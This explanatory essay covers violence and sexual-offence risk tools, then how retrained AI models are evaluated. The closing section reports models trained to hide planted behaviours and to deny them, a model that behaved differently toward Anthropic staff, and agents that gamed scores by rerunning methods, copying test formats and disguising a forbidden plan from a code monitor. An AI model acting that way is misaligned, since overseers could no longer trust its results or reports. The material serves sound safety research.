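*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples from 13 countries, covering almost 25,000 people and nine common tools. For the tools designed to predict violence, a median of 41% of the people rated moderate or high risk were later violent, and 91% of those rated low risk were not. In a quarter of the samples, 27% or fewer of the people rated moderate or high risk were later violent. The median share of people rated moderate or high risk who went on to offend was 23% for tools designed to predict sexual offending and 52% for tools covering any offence.

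Palo Alto University gives 41% as the figure for people classed as high risk, but the group in this review also included everyone rated moderate. The violence tools rated 92% of those who became violent as moderate or high risk, along with 64% of those who did not. The median base rate was 32%, so out of 1,000 people, about 730 would be rated moderate or high, and 294 of them (40%) would become violent. A moderate or high rating therefore raises the estimate only from 32% to 40%. About 26 of the other 270 people would become violent, so a low rating changes the estimate much more, from 32% to 10%.

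The tools look better when only the high and low groups are compared. The diagnostic odds ratio rises from 6.1 to 16.8. But this leaves out the people rated moderate, who are the hardest cases, and a board still has to decide about them.

Fazel and colleagues also estimated that a hospital would have to detain two people rated moderate or high risk to prevent one from offending violently, whereas a 2001 review had put the number at six. The hospital could discharge ten people rated low risk before one of them was violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools are useful for screening out low-risk people, but that no court or board should detain or release anyone on a score alone. That seems right, but with the figures above, the tools screen out only about a quarter of people and fail to screen out nearly two-thirds of those who would never have been violent.

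Base rates also change over time and differ between countries. In *The key role of base rates*, Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025) used 24 studies to estimate how many reoffenders and non-reoffenders each of four widely used tools labels high risk. They then applied the tools to the lowest and highest recent base rates they could find for North America, Western Europe and Australia. One of the tools, ODARA, is a Canadian tool for predicting violence against a partner.

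| Tool and type of reoffending | Lowest base rate | Share of high-risk group who reoffend | Highest base rate | Share of high-risk group who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of Service Inventory-Revised, any offence | 27% | 35% | 53% | 63% |
| ODARA, violence against a partner | 13% | 24% | 46% | 64% |
| VRAG, violence | 13% | 23% | 21% | 35% |
| Static-99R, sexual offences | 2% | 6% | 13% | 33% |

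The range for Static-99R exaggerates how much rates differ between ordinary places. The 2% is a German reconviction rate over three years, while the 13% is a five-year rate for Australian offenders with mental disorders, whose risk was already high. The VRAG figures are more troubling. In the group its developers used, 31% of the men were violent again, and at that rate 48% of the high-risk group would reoffend. Weber and colleagues found no recent base rate for violence close to 31%.

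They advise evaluators to tell courts mainly how a person's score ranks among other offenders, and to treat the expected reoffending rates in the manuals with caution. A rank is safer than a wrong percentage, but it omits the person's likelihood of reoffending, which the court most needs to know. A judge who hears that a man scored higher than 90% of sexual offenders cannot tell whether his risk is nearer 6% or 33%. Research they cite suggests that judges tend to overestimate the risk even when given the rates. Reporting a recent local base rate along with the rank would help the judge more.

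### When the percentages are wrong

A study in Alberta shows poor calibration clearly. In *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised*, Wirove, Olver and Haag (2022) scored the VRAG-R for people whom the province's courts had found not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. The tool ranked them about as well as it ranks other groups, with an AUC of 0.71 for violent reconviction within five years. The table compares the rates that the tool's developers published with the outcomes of the 405 people whom the researchers could follow for five years.

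| VRAG-R risk category | People | Expected to be violent | Reconvicted of violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 87 | 8% | 1% |
| 6 | 43 | 37% | 2% |
| 8 | 30 | 58% | 10% |
| 9 (highest) | 27 | 80% | 19% |
| All nine categories | 405 | 25% | 5% |

The published rates predicted about 101 violent reoffenders, 4.6 times the actual 22. A review board that relied on the manual would have expected four in five people in the top category to be violent, but fewer than one in five were. The AUC still looked good because people in the top category were more dangerous than people in the bottom one.

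Several things could have lowered the rates. Alberta's patients had much lower scores on average than the men in the developers' sample, although that alone should not change the rate among people with the same score. Review boards decide when to discharge patients and can supervise them afterwards, and they may have chosen well. The researchers counted only new convictions, which would miss an assault that ended with a return to hospital. The problem also appeared in a separate study of sexual offenders, who scored higher on average than the developers' sample. In the top category, 54% were violent within five years, well below 80%.

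A badly calibrated tool is often easy to repair if someone has local data, because the ranking can stay and only the percentages need to change. Wirove and colleagues fitted a curve to the Alberta results:

chance of violent reconviction within five years = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2.856 − 0.040 × score))

VRAG-R scores run from −34 to 46. On this curve, a person with a score of 32, about the average in the top category, has a 17% chance of violent reoffending. The chance is 5% for a score of 0 and 2% for a score of −28. The curve is rough because it is based on only 22 violent reoffenders, but its estimates are far closer to the actual rates in Alberta than the manual's are.

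Few studies report the figures that would show whether a tool needs recalibrating. In *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 tools, covering 10,460 people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. Only one study reported calibration, for the Swedish tool FoVOx, and only nine gave figures such as the share of later violent offenders whom the tool had rated high risk. Pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ran from 0.64 for Static-99 to 0.72 for the ten historical items of the HCR-20. The full HCR-20 and the VRAG both scored 0.69.

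Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because their analysis was weak, and above all because they did not test calibration. A study with this rating can still have ranked its patients correctly, so the rating alone is not a reason to discard the AUCs. But it does undermine any percentage that an evaluator quotes from a manual in court.

Some tools avoid the problem by giving no percentages. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) describes an online tool for parole decisions in the US state of Georgia that turns five facts into a rating of low, medium or high, with no information about what the ratings mean or how accurate they are. Without that information, nobody can check the tool's calibration or use it to work out a prisoner's risk.

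### Can a group's rate apply to one man?

In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke put Allport's objection into statistical form. They treated one person as a sample of one, and estimates from small samples have wide margins of error.

The VRAG's developers had 111 men in the fourth of its nine categories, and 17% of them were violent again. Another 111 men from the same population would have had a slightly different rate, and a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 25% for the true rate. When Hart, Michie and Cooke replaced 111 with 1 in the formula, the interval became 1% to 86%. The intervals for the other categories were about as wide, so those for the safest and most dangerous men overlapped. Hart and his colleagues concluded that such estimates were "virtually meaningless" for individuals. They illustrated this with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns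 up a diamond, so the expected win rate is 75%. The interval is 74% to 76% over 10,000 deals, but their method gives 12% to 99% for a single deal.

Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, replied that the formula should use the number of past cases behind the estimate, not 1. That number is still 111 when the estimate is applied to one new man. A card player who has seen the deck knows that his chance of winning one deal is 75%. He does not know whether he will win, but a confidence interval does not measure that kind of uncertainty.

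Other defenders of actuarial tools added in 2010 that an interval for one person's outcome is almost never informative. A man either reoffends or does not, so the outcome is 1 or 0. Any range meant to contain it 95% of the time must include both values unless his risk is below 5% or above 95%. Suppose a test could divide prisoners into a group with a 6% risk and a group with a 94% risk. The test would be very useful to parole boards, but a member of either group would have the same interval. The same objection would apply to Hart's own HCR-20, because a clinician who rates one patient low and another high also implies that their risks differ, and those risks are usually between 5% and 95%.

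In *Authors' reply* (2007), Hart, Michie and Cooke conceded that their use of the formula was flawed, and blamed the tools' developers for using methods that left them no better formula. They kept their conclusion, arguing that if their margins of error were wrong, the correct margins were unknown or impossible to calculate, and a responsible professional should not rely on the tools either way. In 2013, Hart and Cooke tried again with logistic regression, the type of curve fitted in Alberta, using four scores for each of 90 sex offenders. The intervals for individual men were again very wide. This shows little about individuals, because 90 men are too few to estimate the effects of four scores with any precision, and the intervals narrow as the sample grows.

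Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, thinks the dispute arose because Hart and colleagues took the purpose of a probability to be foretelling what will happen, whereas he takes it to be helping people decide what to do. In his example, two sisters inherit nine jars of pennies and bet on whether the next coin drawn from a given jar comes from the Denver mint. A ticket pays a dollar if it does. One sister sets the ticket's price, and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. After 618 draws, their counts happen to match those for the VRAG's nine categories exactly, with Denver coins in place of violent reoffenders. For the fourth jar, one sister sets the price at 17 cents because 17% of the coins drawn from it so far came from Denver. If she could say only that the chance was between 1% and 86%, she would have no reason to prefer 17 cents to 80, and her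 sister could expect to profit by selling her tickets at 80 cents.

The other sister has heard that Denver coins were more common in the older jars. She corrects her estimates accordingly, and would gladly buy the 17-cent ticket because she thinks the true share is higher. An evaluator who accepts the argument for group rates can likewise use better information, and has to use the rate for men like this one only when that is all the evaluator has.

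The argument also shows how to use the proper margin of error. Suppose the law allows a board to hold anyone whose risk is above 30%. The interval for the VRAG's fourth category, 11% to 25%, is entirely below that threshold, so knowing the category's true rate would almost certainly not change the board's decision. If the threshold were 20%, the true rate could be above it. Mossman and Sellke still advise deciding by the estimate, which here means releasing the man, because no other choice is more likely to be right.

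I think the defenders of group rates win the statistical argument. Hart, Michie and Cooke's intervals cannot distinguish a good tool from a useless one, so they are no reason to abandon any tool. But their side has established, though the formula obscured it, that a narrow interval around a category's rate does not mean the men in the category are alike. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 men with identical records reoffended, but half of the men had a 10% risk and half had a 50% risk. A sample of 10,000 such men would give a very precise estimate of 30%, which was no man's true risk. A board that knows only the record should still use 30%, but an evaluator who tells the board that a particular man's risk *is* 30%, as if the tool had measured it like his height, is claiming too much.

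Neither side's intervals account for the largest prediction error discussed in this section. The VRAG-R's developers reported that 80% of people in the top risk category were violent within five years, but in Alberta the figure was 19%. No margin of error based on the developers' own sample would have come close to including 19%, because the Alberta group came from a different population.

### When the two groups are black and white defendants

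A tool's percentages can be accurate for one group but not another. Fazel and Wolf warn that a tool tested only on men will overstate women's risk unless it adjusts for sex. In the Alberta study, the VRAG-R's published rates implied that about ten of the 59 women followed for five years would reoffend violently, but none did.

The best-known argument about groups concerns COMPAS, the commercial tool whose accuracy Dressel and Farid compared with that of lay people. In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and reported that the tool was biased against black people. The reporters counted a score of five or more out of ten as a prediction of reoffending and checked for new arrests over two years.

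| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, scored five or more | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, scored below five | 28% | 48% |
| Of those who scored five or more, reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, both cited correct figures, but from different rows. ProPublica relied on the third and fourth. A black defendant who did not reoffend was almost twice as likely as a white one to have had a high score, and a white defendant who reoffended was much more likely than a black one to have had a low score. The gap in the third row was narrower in the 1,000 cases that Dressel and Farid drew from the same records. In reply, Northpointe cited the last row. A judge who sees a score of five or more should expect about the same rate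 of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and Northpointe held that this makes a score fair.

Researchers soon proved that no ordinary tool could have satisfied both. The proof takes a few lines. Let b be a group's base rate, s the share of its reoffenders labelled high risk, f the share of its non-reoffenders labelled high risk, and v the positive predictive value. The high-risk group then contains b × s reoffenders and (1 − b) × f others, as shares of everyone, so:

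v = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Solving for f gives:

f = s × [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v]

If a high-risk label means the same thing for two groups (equal v) and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each (equal s), but their base rates differ, then f must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. That is, the tool must wrongly label a larger share of that group's non-reoffenders as high-risk. Broward's figures fit the equation, at 0.72 × 1.06 × 0.59 = 0.45 for black defendants and 0.52 × 0.65 × 0.69 = 0.23 for white ones. Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version, for scores with many levels, at about the same time. The only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

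The two agencies at the start of this section show the same conflict in reverse. Their tool had the same error rates at both, flagging 70% of people who reoffended and 30% of those who did not. But 21% of people labelled high-risk reoffended at one agency and 61% at the other, where reoffending was more common.

Somebody therefore has to choose. A judge deciding whether to release someone has good reason to want a score that means the same for everyone, since otherwise she would have to read it differently according to race. A black defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about the third row, which gives his chance of a mistaken high score. A court could equalise that row by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants than for white ones. It would then jail some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same predicted risk, and American courts would probably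 treat that as racial discrimination.

Northpointe's defence also relies on arrests being a fair record of crime. Suppose that 60% of each group committed a new offence, and that police arrested five in six of the black offenders and four in six of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 40%, close to Broward's. A tool perfectly calibrated to those records would give black defendants higher risks, on average, than white defendants who behaved in the same way, and a calibration check against the same records would not detect the error. Arrest records alone cannot show how much of Broward's gap arose this way.

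## Whether tools can detect that someone has changed

A Canadian court can imprison someone indefinitely if it declares him a dangerous offender. Officials reassess his risk after seven years and then every two years to decide whether he has become safe enough to release. A score based on his criminal record gives them little help. Of the ten items on Static-99R, only his age and whether he has ever lived with a partner can still change in his favour, so he will get much the same score at every review whether or not he has reformed. A psychologist could interview him for signs of reform, but interviews are weak evidence, and some prisoners are good at persuading people that they have changed.

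Static risk factors, such as past convictions, cannot improve, so researchers have built tools from dynamic risk factors. These are features, such as drinking or impulsiveness, that are related to reoffending and can change. A person still has to rate the dynamic factors, but a fixed rule combines the ratings.

### STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007

*Assessing the risk of sexual offenders on community supervision* (Hanson, Harris and colleagues, 2007) divided dynamic factors into two kinds. Stable factors, such as alcoholism, last for months or years. Acute factors, such as being drunk or in acute distress, can change within hours and may indicate that a new offence is close. The project produced a scale for each kind, which probation and parole officers use with men who have committed sexual offences.

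| | STABLE-2007 | ACUTE-2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of items | Impulsivity, deviant sexual interests, cooperation with supervision | Access to victims, sexual preoccupation, substance abuse |
| Scoring | 13 items, maximum 26 | 7 items, maximum 21 |
| Time needed | Interview of 90 to 120 minutes, plus a review of the file | 5 to 10 minutes added to a routine meeting |
| Recommended frequency | Every 6 to 12 months | Every meeting |

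In the 2007 project, 156 officers in Canada, Alaska and Iowa rated 997 people after two days of training. Static-99 and STABLE-2007 together had an AUC of 0.76 for sexual reoffending, and 0.84 among officers the researchers classed as "conscientious". These figures are probably too high, because the researchers revised the scales using the same people, and only about 60 men committed a new sexual offence within three years.

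There is better evidence that the ratings are useful. *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, by Lee, Babchishin and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 6,955 people, which found that adding STABLE-2007 to Static-99R improved the prediction of sexual, violent and general reoffending. But a single rating of a changeable feature can predict reoffending, and men's first ratings on these scales still separated reoffenders from others up to five years later. To show that a tool detects reform, researchers have to show that changes in its ratings predict reoffending.

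### How the Violence Risk Scale counts progress

The simplest change score is the second total minus the first. The Violence Risk Scale, which has a version for sexual offenders called the VRS-SO, uses a different method. The VRS-SO has seven static items and 17 dynamic ones, each rated from 0 to 3. A dynamic item rated 2 or 3 counts as a problem to treat, and for each of these the evaluator records which of five stages the man has reached:

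1. Precontemplation: he does not accept that he has a problem.
2. Contemplation: he accepts it but has not acted on it.
3. Preparation: he has begun to make changes.
4. Action: he is working on the problem consistently.
5. Maintenance: he has kept the change up.

After treatment, the evaluator rates the stages of change again. Each stage forward lowers the item's score by half a point, except the step from precontemplation to contemplation, which does not change the score because the person's behaviour has not changed yet.

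| Problem | Rating before | Stage before | Stage after | Points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 3 | Preparation | Maintenance | 1.0 |
| Impulsivity | 2 | Contemplation | Preparation | 0.5 |
| Excuses for offending | 3 | Precontemplation | Contemplation | 0 |

His change score is 1.5. The tool's developers used the records of 913 treated men, followed for at least ten years, to work out how much a given change should lower the forecast for a man with a given starting score. An officer who lowers a man's risk level because the man seems to have reformed has to guess how much to lower it.

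Changes are usually small. Men in the most intensive stream of Canada's national prison programme, which lasted eight to nine months, improved on average by about four points on a dynamic scale with a maximum score of 51.

### Whether the change predicts anything

A fair test of whether improvement predicts less reoffending has to adjust for the starting score. Someone who starts with many problems has more room to improve than someone who starts with few, and is also more likely to reoffend. Without the adjustment, improvement could appear useless or even harmful.

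*A Prospective Multisite Examination of Dynamic Sexual Violence Risk* (Olver, Nicholaichuk and colleagues, 2020) followed 570 treated men for an average of 10.2 years. After adjustment for starting score, the men who reoffended sexually or violently had improved less than the others, by 0.24 to 0.61 standard deviations. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, this corresponds to AUCs of about 0.57 to 0.67. In a second analysis, each point of improvement was associated with a 6% to 12% lower rate of reoffending. A man who improved by four points would therefore reoffend at a rate 23% to 41% lower than a man with the same starting score who had not improved. If 20 in 100 unimproved men reoffended, about 12 to 16 in 100 men with a four-point improvement would.

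In *The Violence Risk Scale*, Lewis, Olver and Wong (2012) found a similar pattern in 150 mostly high-risk violent men, many with psychopathic traits. Over about five years, those whose scores fell more were convicted of less violence. This matters because evaluators worry most about being fooled by men with these traits.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Sowden and Olver (2017), in *Use of the Violence Risk Scale-Sexual Offender Version and the Stable 2007*. They rated 180 men on both tools before and after treatment, and followed them for about ten years. The men improved on both tools by an average of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Improvement on the VRS-SO predicted less violence and less offending in general, but not less sexual offending. Improvement on STABLE-2007 did not predict less reoffending of any type. Fewer than 50 of the men, about a quarter, committed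 a new sexual offence within ten years, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on sexual offending. Small numbers are a weaker explanation for the STABLE-2007 results, because improvement on that tool did not predict the more common types of offence either.

Measurement error may explain part of the failure. If two ratings are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the difference between them is:

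(r − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here r is the share of the variation in one set of ratings that reflects real differences between people, and c is the correlation between the first and second ratings. If r is 0.8, which is good, and c is 0.7, the reliability of the change score is (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 0.33, so two-thirds of the variation in measured change is error. Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the average on a second rating. With the same r, men who first scored 10 points above average would score about 8 above it the next time even if none of them had changed, and an evaluator who overlooked this would mistake the two-point drop for reform.

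The VRS-SO avoids some of this because the evaluator rates progress directly instead of scoring the man again. But the evaluator knows the man has just finished treatment. According to *A multisite examination of sexual violence risk and therapeutic change*, an earlier analysis of the 570 men, the people who treated the men also rated them, and they may have wanted to see progress. Still, wishful ratings would not predict which men avoided reoffending over the next ten years, so the raters must have noticed something real.

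The changes measured in these studies may not have been caused by the treatment. Men who improve may be the ones who would have stopped offending anyway, and Olver and colleagues count ageing among the possible causes of change. The cause matters to a prison deciding whether to pay for the programme, but not to a parole board that wants only a forecast. The findings also call for caution because Mark Olver co-wrote all of these studies and helped design the VRS-SO.

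### Why the latest rating predicts best

An officer who supervises a man in the community can rate him dozens of times. For example, the man might score 2, 3 and 2 on ACUTE-2007, then 9 because he has lost his job and started drinking. The officer could rely on the first score (2), the highest or the latest (both 9), or the average (4).

Babchishin and Hanson (2020), in *Monitoring changes in risk of reoffending*, compared ways of summarizing repeated ACUTE-2007 ratings of 632 men. The latest score and the running average predicted reoffending best. *Risk to reoffend changes over time* (2024), which covers 2,939 men, reports that the latest scores on both ACUTE-2007 and STABLE-2007 predicted sexual reoffending better than the running average, the highest score or the lowest. The latest STABLE-2007 score also improved on prediction from Static-99R alone. Averaging cancels error, so if the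 ratings varied mostly through error, the average should have predicted best. The latest score's advantage suggests that the men's risk was really changing.

Lee and colleagues measured how fast ratings go out of date in two groups, of 795 and 4,221 men. They froze each man's score for a fixed period and ignored any newer ratings within it. For example, if an officer rated a man on 1 March and again on 14 March, and he reoffended on 20 March, the forecast would use the 1 March rating with a 30-day freeze and the 14 March rating with no freeze. Recent ratings predicted reoffending better than old ones on both ACUTE-2007 and STABLE-2007. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating ACUTE-2007 at every meeting, or at least every 30 days. Their results also support repeating STABLE-2007 every six months instead of every twelve, though an agency has to weigh the gain against the time a long interview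 takes.

Recent ratings may predict reoffending better for reasons other than real change. By the tenth meeting the officer knows the man better, so later ratings may be more accurate even if he has not changed. The rating and the outcome can also overlap. Lee and colleagues counted breaches of supervision as reoffending in one of their measures, and in the smaller group their measure of sexual reoffending included breaches such as being with children when a court order forbade it. An officer who learns that a man has been meeting children may raise his score for access to victims and report the breach in the same week, so the high score reflects behavior that has already begun. This problem should be smaller for new violent crimes, which recent ratings also predicted better.

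### Good behaviour in treatment

Repeated ratings of this kind do not help a parole board much, because a prisoner has no access to victims and little chance to drink. The board usually has a report on how he behaved in treatment instead. In *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, Seto and Barbaree (1999) tested whether such reports predict reoffending. They scored 283 sex offenders on their conduct in sessions, homework quality, and apparent motivation and progress, and followed them for an average of 32 months after release.

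The researchers expected the men who behaved well in treatment to do better. Behaviour in treatment was unrelated to failure on parole or to reoffending in general, but the well-behaved men committed more new offences that were serious, meaning violent or sexual. The men with both high psychopathy scores and good behaviour did worst, and were almost four times as likely as the others to commit a serious new offence. Readers could easily conclude that psychopathic men were fooling their therapists, or that treatment was teaching them to manipulate people.

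The finding did not hold up when checked against better records. *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same men for longer, using a national police database that contained more of their offences. Psychopathy still predicted reoffending, but behaviour in treatment no longer did, and the combination of the two no longer stood out. The researchers attributed the difference to the fuller records, not the longer follow-up.

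Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, found nearly the reverse of the 1999 result. They studied 418 men over an average of five years. Among men with high psychopathy scores, those who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner than the others. But the effect was no longer significant once the researchers excluded men who had dropped out of treatment.

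Reviews of many studies have found that dropping out of treatment predicts sexual reoffending. How well a man did in a programme he finished is much less informative. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that men who reoffended and men who didn't differed by 0.14 standard deviations on poor progress in treatment, an AUC of about 0.54, which was not statistically significant. A therapist's general impression of progress seems to be less useful than a change score on the VRS-SO. This may be because the impression reflects things like homework and politeness, which have little to do with why men offend, while the items on the scale have at least some connection with the causes of offending.

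One questionnaire produced a useful measure of change, although questionnaires are easy to fake. *Therapeutic and risk relevance of psychopathy and general criminal attitude change* followed 212 treated men for an average of 12.7 years. Reoffending was lower among men whose answers showed less tolerance of lawbreaking after treatment than before.

### Protective factors

A man may also become safer because he gains something, such as a steady job or a friend who would notice if he started drinking. The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors for violence risk (SAPROF) lists 17 such strengths, 15 of which can change. An evaluator rates each from 0 to 2 for the next six to twelve months, then judges overall protection to be low, moderate or high, and combines the result with that of an ordinary risk tool such as the HCR-20.

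Burghart, de Ruiter and colleagues (2023), in *The Structured Assessment of Protective Factors for Violence Risk (SAPROF)*, pooled 39 articles on the tool and its versions for young people and sexual offenders, covering 5,434 people in 16 countries. For violence after discharge, the SAPROF totals of reoffenders and others differed by 0.63 standard deviations, an AUC of about 0.67. The difference was larger for violence inside institutions (0.88), possibly because staff see more of what happens there than police see outside. Adding SAPROF scores to those from a risk tool improved the prediction of violence, but not of sexual offending.

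Only three of the articles tested whether gains on the original SAPROF predict less offending. Each point gained was associated with 6% lower odds of violent reoffending, after adjusting for initial risk. A man with a 30% chance of violent reoffending would have about a 24% chance if he gained five points. The effect on general reoffending was half as large. Neither the one study of sexual reoffending nor the one study of change on the youth version found a significant effect.

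Burghart and colleagues rated nearly all the studies at high risk of bias, usually because too few people had reoffended, and none of the articles reported calibration. De Ruiter helped design the SAPROF and receives royalties from it. The evidence on change comes from an even narrower group of researchers, since Olver co-wrote two of the three articles and one of the tool's designers co-wrote the third.

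### Years without an offence

The clearest sign that someone has become safer is years in the community without a new recorded offence. In 2014, Karl Hanson, Andrew Harris, Leslie Helmus and David Thornton calculated how the risk of a new sexual offence falls with time. The table shows their results for men in the highest-risk group on Static-99R.

| Years free of sexual offences | Chance of a new sexual offence in the next five years | Chance in the invented example below |
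|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 8% |
| 10 | 4.2% | 4% |

The fall could happen even if no one reformed. Suppose 25 of every 100 high-risk men have a 78% chance of reoffending in any five-year period, and the other 75 have a 3% chance. About 22 reoffend in the first five years, nearly all of them from the dangerous 25. Only five or six dangerous men remain among the 78 who have not reoffended, so that group's average five-year risk drops to 8%. After ten years only one or two remain, and the average drops to 4%. Each man's risk stays the same throughout, and the average falls because the dangerous men reoffend and leave the group.

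Real groups probably contain both men who have changed and men who were never very dangerous, but the distinction makes no difference to the forecast. A man from the highest-risk group who has spent ten years in the community without a recorded sexual offence has a risk of about 4%, and an evaluator who still quotes 22% because his convictions are the same overstates his risk about fivefold. These figures count only recorded offences, so the true rates are higher at every point. The scales' developers have accepted the argument, and Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021) added a section to *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* on how to allow for offence-free time since release.

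Years in the community without a new offence lower a man's estimated risk because he had the opportunity to offend. Ten years without an offence in a prison that has no potential victims are much weaker evidence, so a prisoner serving an indefinite sentence cannot earn this reduction until someone takes the risk of releasing him.

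## How retrained AI systems are checked

AI developers also have to judge whether a language model has changed after they train it further to remove an unwanted behaviour. They can run the model through a fixed set of tests and count the failures, or have specialists investigate it in whatever way looks promising. The leading companies do both, and AI systems now do much of the work.

### Retraining

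A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts automatically. If a model agrees with users who state something false, no line of code is responsible, so developers train it on conversations in which the answer politely corrects the user. This shifts the weights to make such answers more likely. Afterwards the model may correct users in general, or only in conversations that resemble the examples.

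Further training can also remove the sign of a fault without removing the fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against the regulation of AI. When asked, models that had learned the behaviours from synthetic documents admitted them for about 51% of prompts, and models that had learned them from sample conversations did so for about 9%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The most effective method cut the two rates to about 2% and 1%, but the models still showed the planted behaviours far more often than the original model did. A developer who only asked the models about their behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the retraining had removed it.

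### Counting failures

Systematic measurement requires a fixed set of scenarios, a rule for scoring the answers, and the failure rate before and after retraining. For example, if a test has 200 scenarios in which a user presses the model to produce a false statement, and the model does so in 40 of them before retraining and six afterwards, its failure rate falls from 20% to 3%.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, turn such results into the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

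share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

In the example the share of correct answers rises from 80% to 97%, which closes 0.17 ÷ 0.20, or 85%, of the gap.

A narrow fix can be enough to pass a single test, so Chen and colleagues use three to five tests for each fault and combine the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is only 43%. A method that brings no improvement on one test scores zero overall. The precaution seems justified, because methods chosen for their results on a single test did not improve the models' behaviour more widely.

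A computer can check whether an answer matches the correct one, but deciding whether a model has helped with a harmful request takes some judgment. Researchers usually give that job to another language model with written instructions. Chen and colleagues' instructions for grading responses to jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get round a model's safety training, score a clear refusal as 1 and concrete help as 8 to 10. The grade depends on the worst moment in the conversation.

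### What zero failures can show

Suppose the retrained model passes every scenario. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would therefore pass all 3,000 trials with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test rules out failure rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not 0.1% itself or anything lower. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.

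| Trials, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The tests in Chen and colleagues' study averaged about 200 examples each. A system could score perfectly on one of them and still have a fault that appears once in every 67 conversations.

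The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the model. A developer learns little more from three thousand rewordings of ten situations than from the ten situations themselves. One model in *AuditBench* gave only enthusiastic feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so it could pass any number of scenarios in which nobody mentioned working there. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports an experiment in which suppressing that recognition modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour.

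### Ten faults and 1,601 attempts to repair them

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether AI systems could do the retraining themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already provided some evidence that they could. It described an AI agent that retrained models with little human help, after which the models showed political bias and agreed with users' mistakes less often, among other improvements.

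The new study covered ten faults that nobody had planted, including deception, invented facts, breaches of privacy and excessive agreement with users. For each fault, the researchers picked a small, openly available model that clearly had it. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, worked on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a retraining method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and received a score. It could see the other copies' results, but never the test questions.

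The scores alone would have overstated how well the methods worked, because each winning method was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 retrained models all have a true pass rate of 90% on a 200-question test, the best of them will probably score about 95% by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one more test for each fault, hidden from the agents. The top method beat the unrepaired model on this hidden test for all ten faults. The methods that the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

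They then ran a less predictable check with Petri, a tool Anthropic released to let other researchers automate such investigations. One language model invents a new scenario and talks to the model under test for several turns, and a judge scores the conversation against written instructions. Petri has elements of both clinical and actuarial judgment, since the questions are open-ended and the scoring follows a rule. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every fault.

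Twenty-eight human researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their best idea did worse than the agents' best method on all seven faults the researchers attempted. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. But the agents spent days testing and revising their ideas, which the human researchers could not do, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

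Some of the agents tried to cheat, which bears on how far to trust measurements of this kind. A monitoring system found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others wrote training data that copied the format of a test, or disguised a forbidden plan from the system that reviewed their code. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating, and only one lucky repeat ranked among the top three methods for its fault. They note that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection, but that an agent more intent on a high score might.

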